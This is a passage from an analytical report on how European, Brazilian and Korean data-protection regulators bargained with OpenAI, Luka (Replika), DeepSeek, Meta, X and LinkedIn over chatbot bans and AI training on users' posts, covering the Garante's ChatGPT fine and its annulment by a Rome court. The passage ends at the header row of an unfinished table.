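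The opt-out for users predated the Garante's intervention. OpenAI had accepted such requests through its support staff since the launch in November 2022 and had put a form online in February 2023, a month before the leak. OpenAI acknowledged at the hearing that it had introduced the form for non-users after the Garante intervened.

The change of legal basis is the clearest example of compliance in form. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. OpenAI chose this option, which the Garante had expressly allowed, and continued training its models as before. The company later said it had only ever relied on contract to run the service, not to train the models, in which case the condition changed very little.

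Correcting false statements was much harder. When someone complains that ChatGPT has produced a false statement about them, OpenAI tries to correct the model with further training. If that fails, it filters the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers. The filter can protect the person who complained, but ChatGPT may still generate false statements about other people.

The Garante accepted a weaker age gate than it had ordered. Its press release said that new users in Italy would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI also admitted users aged 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had agreed, and a child could answer either question falsely. The Garante still allowed the service to return and later counted the gate in OpenAI's favour.

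None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to delete its training data or retrain a model. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data used in the first stage of training came from public sources, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance because the models needed it to learn how language works. It promised to filter out the data of people who asked for erasure when training future models, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

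### The conditions that fell due after ChatGPT came back

OpenAI met its first deadline on age verification by submitting a list of five possible methods, ranging from Italy's public digital identity system to credit card checks. The Garante replied in June that OpenAI was responsible for choosing. On 29 September, a day before the final deadline, OpenAI named Yoti, an age-check firm. After a short trial, it settled on three methods. Users could take a selfie from which software estimates their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a tiny credit card payment.

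This changed who could use the product. Yoti told OpenAI only whether a user had passed, so OpenAI did not receive the selfies or documents. But the selfie method had a stated average error of 1.79 years, which is large for telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

The information campaign went badly from the start. The Garante wanted OpenAI to use radio, television, newspapers and websites to tell Italians that it had probably collected their data and that they could have it erased. The wording was to be agreed with the Garante beforehand. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that *La Repubblica* had interviewed its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and that OpenAI had bought space in two newspapers. It had also put up a web page and started on a video, which it hoped to publish through the Garante's channels. OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected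 strongly three days later.

OpenAI then offered radio and television messages. In June the Garante told OpenAI that the plans fell below expectations and refused to lend its logo. The agreed campaign never ran. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding and said it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, no marketing department and just under five weeks to organise everything. It offered to run a new campaign. OpenAI's explanation may well be true. The theory of responsive regulation is hard to apply to such cases, because a regulator cannot easily tell a company that is stalling from one that is disorganised.

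The timing suggests that OpenAI was more willing to comply while ChatGPT was blocked. It delivered at least something on all seven conditions for restoring the service in Italy, two days early. It then missed the first deadline after the service returned, which was for a public information campaign. The Garante had reserved the power to suspend ChatGPT again but sent letters instead, and it did not open formal proceedings until January 2024, eight months after the missed deadline. If it had made the campaign a condition of ChatGPT's return, the two sides would probably have agreed on the wording.

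### The European taskforce

The suspension order also prompted other authorities to act. In response, the European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce on ChatGPT on 13 April 2023 (Orlando, 2023). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's critical history, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The taskforce was meant to coordinate these investigations.

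The taskforce published a report of its preliminary views in May 2024. It said that OpenAI must explain plainly how ChatGPT produces its answers and how unreliable they can be, because OpenAI trains its models to produce likely text, which is not necessarily accurate, and many users will take the answers as fact. The taskforce added that such a warning does not release OpenAI from its legal duty to keep personal data accurate.

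By then, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had brought the company under the one-stop-shop, and the taskforce noted in a footnote to the report that national authorities should transfer their pending cases about continuing breaches to Ireland. Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that this may have absorbed or frozen several investigations. As of March 2026, no authority outside Italy had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

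### The €15 million fine

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month media campaign whose content the Garante would approve in advance. OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

| Breach | When it happened | Fine |
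|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training, poor notices and no age checks | Before the bargain | €9 million |
| Failure to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | Before the bargain | €320,000 |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | After the bargain | €5.68 million |

OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not foreseen its success. It said the GDPR applied only once people in Europe had discovered the chatbot and started using it as a service. The Garante answered that a company which puts a free service online worldwide intends to offer it in Europe too. OpenAI had completed its first draft assessment of the legal basis on 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI also said that no law required it to verify ages and that it had accepted the conditions on age checks voluntarily. The Garante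 pointed out that OpenAI's own terms required teenagers to have a parent's permission, which the company had no means of checking.

Most of the decision concerns the period before OpenAI's bargain with the Garante. The Garante assessed the privacy policy in force on 30 March 2023 and never ruled on whether the notices OpenAI wrote to get the suspension lifted were good enough. It treated those notices, the age gate and OpenAI's efforts to limit personal data in training as reasons for a lower fine. But it gave OpenAI little credit for the short duration of the breaches, because they had stopped only after the Garante intervened.

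The only breach after the bargain that the Garante penalised was OpenAI's failure to run the promised campaign, which accounted for more than a third of the total fine. That part was about 0.6% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, and the company learned of it a year and a half after missing the deadline. When a regulator and a provider deal with each other repeatedly, a penalty that small and that late gives the provider little reason to keep its promises.

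The Garante left the two hardest questions to the Irish regulator. The first concerned false statements about people, a problem the Garante considered far from solved. It described OpenAI's efforts as a work in progress, and sent the file to Ireland because the breach was still continuing when OpenAI established itself there. The second was whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training. The Garante had ordered OpenAI to choose a legal basis but never decided whether the choice was lawful.

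### The Rome court's suspension and annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The order to run a new campaign lapsed automatically while the case was pending. On 21 March 2025, the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

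The judge, Damiana Colla, upheld the first ground, on jurisdiction, and did not examine the other nine. OpenAI had formed its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the suspension order, but the Irish regulator did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had opened its formal proceedings.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date and had to hand over only the continuing ones. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board about companies that move during an investigation, which deals "mainly" with continuing breaches. The judge replied that the word "mainly" did not limit the opinion to those breaches. According to the same opinion, any pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. She added that if jurisdiction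 depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew who was entitled to judge it, and one case could be split between authorities. This had happened here, because other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

Judge Colla accepted that the Garante had acted lawfully when it opened the proceedings in January 2024, but found that it should have handed them over three weeks later. The 2023 orders were not at issue, and OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU when the Garante issued them. The ruling therefore does little to weaken an authority's power to suspend a chatbot whose provider has no European base. But it makes postponing the penalty risky, because the provider may have established itself elsewhere in the EU by then. The Garante could have fined OpenAI without this problem in the nine months between the missed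 campaign deadline and the recognition of OpenAI's Irish establishment.

Some commentators see a loophole. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) tells providers that they can manage legal risk strategically through their choice of country and how fast they get recognition there. But OpenAI said it was already setting up its Irish company before the leak, so it probably did not move to escape the Italian case.

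It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. The day after the ruling, it said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which came out in late May. A notice on its website in place of Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the text's removal as temporary. The press summary of its annual report, Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), came out in July and does not mention the judgment, though it mostly covers the previous year. ADVANT Nctm wrote in June that Ireland's Data Protection Commission would "presumably" take up the alleged breaches. It is also unclear whether the Commission has done so.

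### Which changes lasted

The changes outlived the suspension by at least a year. In April 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that the measures it had added after the intervention were now built into the company. It had revised its privacy notice again in December 2023, effective February 2024, and the new version still covered training. The Garante's own evidence ends with its November 2024 decision, and the Italian file has since lost its legal force. Someone in Italy could check in an afternoon whether the forms, notices and age checks are still in place in late 2026.

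OpenAI extended some of the changes beyond Italy. The Garante had demanded objection tools "at least" for people in Italy, and OpenAI opened its form to people across Europe. It later published a separate privacy policy for the European Economic Area, which Cross-Border Data Forum attributes partly to simultaneous pressure from several authorities. OpenAI did not extend the Yoti age checks. Its assessment of the system covered only users in Italy, and the order did not require it to do the same for children elsewhere. Offering a web form in thirty countries costs about the same as offering it in one, but an age check deters some users wherever it is used.

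The Garante's contribution to this is harder to determine. OpenAI and its lawyers had begun documenting the company's legal basis in January 2023, and it had updated its privacy policy two weeks before the suspension, so some improvement was coming anyway. Later events gave OpenAI other reasons to protect young users. In 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company in California, and within weeks it announced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages. The EU's rules for very large online services, which now cover ChatGPT, also include duties towards minors. Any age checks ChatGPT now runs across Europe may therefore have little to do with the Italian order.

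The best evidence of the Garante's influence is limited to two changes. OpenAI acknowledged that it added the objection form for non-users after the intervention, and the Garante found that the company committed to considering age verification only after the April order. Both changes went beyond wording, and the second restricted access to the product.

### Effective leverage or overreach

Italian commentators were divided within days. Razzante (2023) welcomed the order as a timely halt in the column *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, published in the newspaper *Il Foglio*, Scudiero (2023) objected that the Garante had in effect imposed the moratorium on generative AI that Elon Musk was calling for. Scudiero also found the demand for age checks paradoxical, because they require more AI and more personal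 data. The Yoti system partly confirmed this, because Italians now had to show a face, an identity document or a bank card to a firm they had never dealt with. The problem remained, though it was reduced by the rule that OpenAI should receive only the result of the check.

Three years later, Cross-Border Data Forum makes the case for both sides. It calls the suspension effective because, within weeks, it forced concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and it doubts that OpenAI would have made them voluntarily. This is somewhat generous, since OpenAI already had an opt-out for users and real age verification took until the autumn. But the non-user form alone gave a right to millions of people who had no dealings with OpenAI and no bargaining power.

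The same article is scathing about the results of formal enforcement. It finds the breaches at ChatGPT's launch hard to dispute but questions whether the fine was proportionate, since it was close to the €20 million that Clearview AI had to pay for building a face-recognition database from people's photos. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, presents the annulment as a landmark victory. Commercially it was, because OpenAI no longer has to pay the fine or run the campaign, but OpenAI did not win a ruling that its conduct had been lawful.

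Formal decisions also clarify the law for other companies, and the critics have a strong argument here. OpenAI and the Garante could agree on where to put a link to a privacy notice, but they could not decide between themselves whether the law allows a company to train a model on the personal data of people who never agreed to it. The Garante left that question to Ireland, and the court did not need to decide it. A provider launching a chatbot in Italy in late 2026 can learn from the case which forms and age checks will get a suspension lifted, but not whether its use of training data is legal.

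## Blocked chatbots: Replika and DeepSeek

Two months before it suspended ChatGPT, the Garante used the same emergency power against Replika, a much smaller chatbot run by the San Francisco company Luka. Replika gives each user a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. Luka blocked its Italian users and spent months negotiating a return. In January 2025, the Garante also blocked DeepSeek, after the Chinese company replied that European law did not apply to it. Within weeks, DeepSeek was negotiating with South Korea's privacy regulator, and its app returned to Korean app stores that April.

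### Replika: the order and the bargain

The Garante acted after journalists tested Replika and reported risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the Garante also found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were under age. It noted that app store reviewers had complained of inappropriate sexual content. Luka was selling sexting as part of its paid subscription at the time, according to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*. Luka also advertised Replika as a way to calm anxiety and improve mood, and the Garante thought that affecting people's moods could increase the risk to fragile users.

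Luka had to stop processing the data of everyone in Italy, including adults, and it blocked both the app and the website there. The following account comes mainly from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision in which it later fined the company. Luka first asked the Garante to lift the block on 31 March 2023, one day after the suspension of ChatGPT. This timing may partly explain why Luka waited much longer than OpenAI to have its block lifted. It asked again in April and attended a hearing in May. On 22 June, the Garante suspended the block on six conditions. Luka wrote on 14 July that it had met them all and would activate the measures when Replika reopened in Italy.

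| What the Garante required in June 2023 | What Luka said it had done by July 2023 | What the Garante found in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An updated privacy policy, shown before sign-up | Added it to the sign-up process | Clearer legal bases, but only in English, vague on how long Luka keeps data and misleading on transfers to the US |
| An age gate on every sign-up page | Added one for over-18s | Users can change their date of birth afterwards without any check |
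| A cooling-off period, so that rejected minors cannot just enter another date | Set a 24-hour wait, tied to the account and a browser cookie | Private browsing and a new email address get around it, even if the address does not exist |
| An easy way to use data rights | Provided one | No fault recorded |
| A plan to keep under-18s out | Built language analysis that asks users who identify as minors to confirm their age | It reacts only to unmistakable statements such as "I am under 18" |
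| A plan for reporting inappropriate content | Let users flag replies and give feedback | The button exists, but the Garante could not tell what it does |

Five of the six conditions concern privacy paperwork or minors. Only the reporting button could do much for emotionally fragile adults, although the Garante had named them as a reason for the block.

### Whether the order ended erotic role-play

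Luka also restricted erotic role-play. In March 2023 it told the Garante that only people who had been active users on 1 February could still have sexual conversations with Replika. By then, nobody in Italy could sign up, so the limit on new users must have affected people in other countries. Researchers later studied how Replika's users reacted to losing the feature.

It is uncertain whether the order caused the restriction. The cut-off date is the day before the order, and Luka listed the restriction among its responses to it. But the Garante had objected to children seeing sexual content and had not told Luka to withhold it from adults, in Italy or elsewhere. Luka could comply by blocking Italian users. A company that wants a block lifted also has good reason to present any recent change as a concession. The order probably sped up a decision that Luka was already under pressure to make,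 since the press reports and user complaints behind the Italian case were public.

Luka went further for Italy, promising on 14 June 2023 to end all sexual conversations there and to offer a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. It argued that requiring a payment card for the paid version would add an age check. This was the biggest change Luka offered, but the Garante did not mention it in any of the six conditions it set eight days later. Luka could therefore have dropped the promise without breaching the order, and the Garante's account of its 2025 tests does not cover it.

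### The 2025 fine and the faults that remained

The Garante sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka did not reply or ask for a hearing. In a May 2025 press release titled *AI*, the Garante announced a €5 million fine and a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model.

The tests behind the last column of the table amount to an official retest, 21 months after Luka said it had complied. Luka had kept the age gate and improved its privacy policy, but a child could still get in with little effort. Some of these faults were already visible in Luka's promises. It had told the Garante in 2023 that the cooling-off period relied partly on a browser cookie, which does not carry over into a private window. Other faults are harder to excuse, such as the lack of an Italian privacy policy two years after the block, since a translation is cheap.

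All the infringements the Garante declared date from 2 February 2023, before the bargain. It gave Luka 30 days to fix the faults it found in 2025 and 60 days to report back. A provider in Luka's position could reasonably conclude that weak compliance after a block leads to another list of instructions. OpenAI, by contrast, had been fined separately for its missed campaign.

Luka has challenged the decision in court, and it is unclear whether a judge has ruled. Luka could argue jurisdiction, the issue that decided OpenAI's case. It had told the Garante that staff in the Netherlands helped make decisions about its models, so the Dutch authority should lead. The Garante rejected this because Luka never named a Dutch company or produced any document proving that one existed. Luka's argument therefore looks much weaker than OpenAI's.

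The Garante has since fined the operator of Character.AI, another companion chatbot, partly over age checks. The fine, issued in July 2026, was far smaller at €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

### DeepSeek in Italy: a refusal and a ban

DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of the US App Store in January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to QuotidianoPiù (2025), but replied the next day. They said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

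When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app had indeed gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked in Italy and existing users could log in. This showed that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which brings a foreign company under the GDPR. The same day, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante found several breaches, including an English-only privacy policy, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU.

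The Garante had imposed a provisional limit on Replika, but it called its limit on DeepSeek definitive, even though it was only opening its investigation of DeepSeek. It also set no conditions for lifting the DeepSeek ban. DeepSeek could work out what to fix from the list of breaches, but it had no assurance that fixing the breaches would be enough.

The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, which probably overstates its practical effect in describing DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. DeepSeek's website was reachable on the day of the ban. The company also later added an Italian warning to settle its consumer-law case, which would be of little use if nobody in Italy could open the chat. Because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, other companies can also offer them without using the service the Garante banned.

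*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces how DeepSeek slowly became more cooperative in Europe. Two weeks after the Italian ban, DeepSeek added a section for European users to its privacy policy. The section gave a legal basis for each use of data and stated plainly that DeepSeek stores data in China. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative on 28 May 2025, a week after the Greek data protection authority ordered it to.

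Berlin's data protection commissioner had less success with DeepSeek. On 6 May 2025, the commissioner asked the company to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. In June, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Both companies still offered it in their German stores in January 2026.

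### DeepSeek in South Korea: ten weeks to a deal

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English. It had no local representative, so the country's Personal Information Protection Commission emailed its questions. DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected some Korean rules and appointed a representative. On 15 February, at the commission's request, it withdrew its app from Korean app stores. Existing users kept the app, and the website stayed open to everyone, according to Benzinga Korea, which cites Reuters. This was much milder than the Italian ban.

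The commission's findings, published on 24 April, said that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. One of the companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received the text that people typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services for security and to improve the user experience. The commission considered it unnecessary to send full prompts for these purposes, and DeepSeek had stopped doing so on 10 April.

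DeepSeek made other changes during the inspection. It submitted a Korean privacy policy in March. It withdrew a statement that it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", saying that it had drafted the text before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. It had also claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had not checked users' ages at sign-up, and it introduced an age check during the inspection, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

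The commission then recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, improve its security and keep the Korean policy public. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such recommendations within ten days is bound by them as if by a formal order. DeepSeek's app returned to the stores on 28 April, after about ten weeks away. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations and had 60 days to report on its compliance. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial, so it is unclear how many of the recommendations are binding.

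The commission planned follow-up inspections, but there is little sign of their results. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The occasion was the final round of a competition for the best examples of proactive administration, which sounds more like the agency presenting a success than reporting the results of an inspection.

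### Why the outcomes differed

Market size explains little about whether the companies negotiated. Italy has slightly more people than South Korea, yet DeepSeek bargained with South Korea. Luka told the Garante that Italians were a minimal share of its users, but it still negotiated for months to get them back. Christakis and Raj point out that DeepSeek could grow without Europe, since its worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model. This helps explain its indifference to Italy but not its bargaining with South Korea, since it could have grown without that market too.

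Legal presence does not distinguish the cases either. When the regulators stepped in, DeepSeek had no representative in Italy or South Korea, and Luka could not prove that it had an office in the EU. DeepSeek appointed its Korean representative after talks began, so this looks more like a result of cooperation than a cause of it.

Christakis and Raj give more weight to the Korean commission's reputation. In January 2025, a month before DeepSeek withdrew its app, the commission had ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* treats that order as a sign of the regulator's new strength. DeepSeek may well have noticed the order, but it had dismissed the Garante even though that regulator also had a reputation, having blocked Replika and ChatGPT.

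The content of the demands fits the cases better. Luka received six conditions and DeepSeek received a list of specific corrections in South Korea, but in Italy DeepSeek received a ban with no stated conditions for lifting it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek denied that the GDPR applied to it before the Garante had demanded anything except information, and because regulators tend to write lists for companies that are already talking to them.

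DeepSeek's other dealings in Europe suggest that how much a demand requires matters at least as much as how clear it is. When the Greek authority told DeepSeek to appoint a representative, it hired a Vienna firm within a week. Berlin's request was also clear, but complying would have meant leaving the German app stores or changing how the service handles data in China. The South Korean commission succeeded partly because it asked for less than Berlin did, on terms closer to the Greek ones. Its head of investigations noted that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek's failure was not telling users or getting their permission, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. DeepSeek could fix much of that with a better policy and a consent process, but the Garante and the Berlin commissioner objected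 to the storage of data in China itself, which a notice would not change.

Berlin's legal argument was also open to challenge. Christakis has argued that a foreign company collecting data directly from users in the EU is not making a "transfer" under the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad, although it must still keep the data secure. A provider has less reason to make an expensive change if it thinks it could win in court.

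The ease of evading a block probably mattered more in Italy than in South Korea. DeepSeek had already pulled its app from the Italian stores before the ban, so the Garante was threatening to take away something the company had largely given up, and the website remained available. The Korean website also stayed open, but the commission there could offer DeepSeek a return to the app stores within weeks. Luka, by contrast, blocked Italians from both its app and its website, and only the Garante could let it return without the risk of further penalties.

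### The four durability questions

| | Replika in Italy | DeepSeek in Italy | DeepSeek in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the practice change? | Partly: Luka added an age gate and restricted sexual content | Hardly: DeepSeek withdrew its app and later rewrote its European privacy policy, but still stores data in China | Partly: DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano and added an age check |
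| Can an outsider test it? | Yes for the age gate and the sexual content, no for training | Yes for access to the service and the policy, no for how DeepSeek handles data in China | Yes for the age check and the policy, no for the deletion of prompts |
| Did it last? | The age gate did, with serious gaps; the fate of the promise on sexual content in Italy is unclear | There was no bargain to keep; the ban was still in force in March 2026 | Unclear, since the commission has closed the case without a known retest |
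| Did it spread? | The limit on sexual content for new users applied outside Italy | The new policy section covers the whole European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | The Korean policy did not; it is unclear whether DeepSeek stopped sending other countries' prompts to Volcano |

The evidence on Replika is better partly because the Garante's investigation took so long. It was still open in 2025, which gave staff a reason to try the sign-up page again before writing the decision. If the Garante had closed the case in July 2023, when Luka reported that it had met all six conditions, the public record would show a fully successful bargain.

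## Pauses in training AI on users' posts

OpenAI and Luka could not serve Italian users while the Garante's orders were in force. The damage is less visible when a regulator stops a company from training AI on its users' posts. The app and existing models keep working, but the company loses potentially valuable data it wanted for its next model. Meta told a German court in 2025 that it needed European users' posts to teach its AI about regional customs, according to the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published.

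Timing also matters more than it does with a chatbot ban, which an authority can impose at any time and lift later, because an authority can keep a post out of a model only before the company trains on it. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner tells users that training builds their data into a model irrevocably, that current technology cannot remove its influence, and that a later objection works only for future training. A company could delete the whole model and train another without the disputed data. South Korea's regulator ordered this in the Kakao Pay case, but none of the bargains with Meta, X or LinkedIn is known to have required it. A regulator's bargaining power is therefore greatest before training starts, though the regulator regains some when the company wants new data for its next model.

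### Meta's pause in the EU and Britain

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission in March 2024 that it planned to train its large language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. In June it told users that training would start on the 26th. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, and GRIP reported that the plan covered material dating back to 2007. Meta paused the plan on 14 June without being ordered to. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) credits "intensive engagement" with Meta, and Meta told users that it was postponing the plan because of feedback from regulators. The complaints must have added to the pressure. Meta called the pause a "step backwards for European innovation", according to Silicon Republic.

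The Irish regulator used the pause to seek a common European position. In September it asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. The opinion sets general criteria and does not judge any company. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since people may be able to extract some of the data from it. Where a company relies on legitimate interest, extra safeguards, such as an unconditional opt-out before training, can allow that interest to outweigh people's rights. If a company trained a model unlawfully, its later use of the model may be unlawful too. Authorities can order deletion of the model, but only where milder measures are not enough and deletion is proportionate. The opinion thus gave companies a good reason to offer safeguards, while deletion remained possible but unlikely.

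Meta sent Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) new documents in February 2025 and announced in April that it would start training on 27 May. The DPC collected comments from other European authorities and made recommendations. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed. Among other changes, Meta notified all users again, gave them more time, and made its objection form easier to use and available inside the apps. It also told them how to make all their old posts private, which would keep those posts out of the training data. The form let users exercise a right to object that the GDPR already gives them when a company relies on legitimate interest.

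Meta also updated how it removes identifying details from posts, filters the training data and filters the model's output. These changes could do more for people who never open a settings page, but outsiders cannot easily check the first two.

The regulator also required Meta to report on whether the safeguards worked. In May 2025, it expected that report in October. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, instead says the report is due once Meta has completed a training run with European data, and does not explain the change. A report delivered then could improve the next model, but the first would already have learned from the data. The annual report also states that the regulator "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the posts.

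Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also asked Meta to pause, and it welcomed the company's decision to do so in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Meta said that the delay would let it deal with specific British requests before it started training, according to Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash*. The British pause was much shorter. In September 2024, Meta announced that it would go ahead, with a simpler objection form and more time to object. The ICO said that it had not approved the training and would monitor it, much as its Irish counterpart did later.

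### The Cologne case

Several European authorities remained uneasy about the restart. Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner referred to "serious data protection and privacy concerns" in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities had warned users to object if they did not want Meta to use their posts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Hamburg also opened urgent proceedings and intended to ban Meta from training on German users' data for at least three months.

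Meanwhile, Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. It argued that Meta had not shown it needed the data and that the posts would include sensitive information, which the GDPR protects more strictly. It also said that Meta's safeguards would have little practical effect. Finally, it cited the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent.

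The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training date. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective method that would intrude less. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the judges put Meta's interest above the users' rights, noting that Meta had told users about the plan the year before and that users could object. They also held that Meta would not be "combining" data under the Digital Markets Act, because it would put partly de-identified fragments from Facebook and Instagram into one training set without linking any particular person's posts. The judges acknowledged that some German scholars read the law differently, and they could not put the question to the European Commission or the EU's top court in urgent proceedings. The decision is final in those proceedings, but either side can still bring a full case.

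Hamburg also did not impose the ban it had planned. Its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the court that Meta could lawfully use posts published after mid-2024, by which time users had heard about Meta's training plan. On 27 May his office told the public that training had begun.

The objection form and the de-identification both came out of the talks with the Irish regulator, and both helped Meta in court. This resembles the deference to employers' procedures that Edelman found among American judges. The Cologne judges did weigh what the safeguards meant for users, but they had little chance in a summary review to check whether the safeguards worked.

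### Brazil's suspension order

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, took a harder line. On 2 July 2024, less than a week after Meta's new privacy policy took effect, it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' data. The penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Ignoring the order for the 59 days it lasted would have cost Meta about half a million dollars. Meta was probably more worried about how the ANPD would treat it in the rest of the investigation if it disobeyed.

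The ANPD compared how Meta treated Brazilians and Europeans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* notes that Meta had told Europeans about the plan through emails and app notifications. Brazilians could learn of it only from an updated policy page and had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The ANPD also doubted that people who had posted for friends and family years earlier could have expected Meta to train AI on those posts. It thought the posts could reveal religion, politics or sexuality, and it found no explanation in the policy of how the training served children's interests.

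Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider and described the safeguards it intended to add. On 10 July the authority refused, because Meta had given no dates and no evidence that any of the safeguards were in place. It asked for a work plan with a timetable. It also gave Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped training AI on users' posts, after Meta said that confirming this sooner was technically unfeasible.

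Meta's second attempt succeeded on 30 August, when the ANPD lifted the order for adults' data in exchange for a compliance plan. Meta would notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training, and offer an opt-out that took fewer clicks and was open to people without accounts. It would also replace identifying details with codes before training and guard against attempts to reverse this. Meta still could not train on data from under-18s.

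This sequence follows the enforcement pyramid fairly closely. The ANPD recommended changes to Meta's privacy policy in 2021, issued an order three years later, and eased enforcement only when it had a plan with dates. The case is weaker evidence that commitments spread between countries, because Brazilians got roughly the notice Meta had already given Europeans through their own regulator's intervention. The ANPD left open whether legitimate interest could justify the training at all, and its investigation continued after the order ended.

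### X and LinkedIn

X began using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models on 7 May 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission negotiated with the company at length before applying to the High Court that August, a step it said no lead authority had taken before. The case ended with a permanent undertaking from X.

After the settlement, the court struck out the case without ruling on whether the training was legal. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether X had a legal basis for training Grok on public posts, whether the training was compatible with the purposes for which X held the posts, and whether users knew enough about it. X answered several rounds of questions, but the regulator was still gathering information at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

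In March 2025 LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, told the regulator that it planned to start training its own models on European members' data in early November. After the talks it improved its notices, as Meta had, but it also agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period. It strengthened the measures that keep out data from under-18s and added filters for sensitive material, such as trade union content on certain pages and groups. The regulator did not approve this training either, but said that LinkedIn had addressed its concerns well enough that it saw no need to intervene further for the time being. It required LinkedIn to report within five months of starting the training.

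| Case | What stopped | For how long | What changed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
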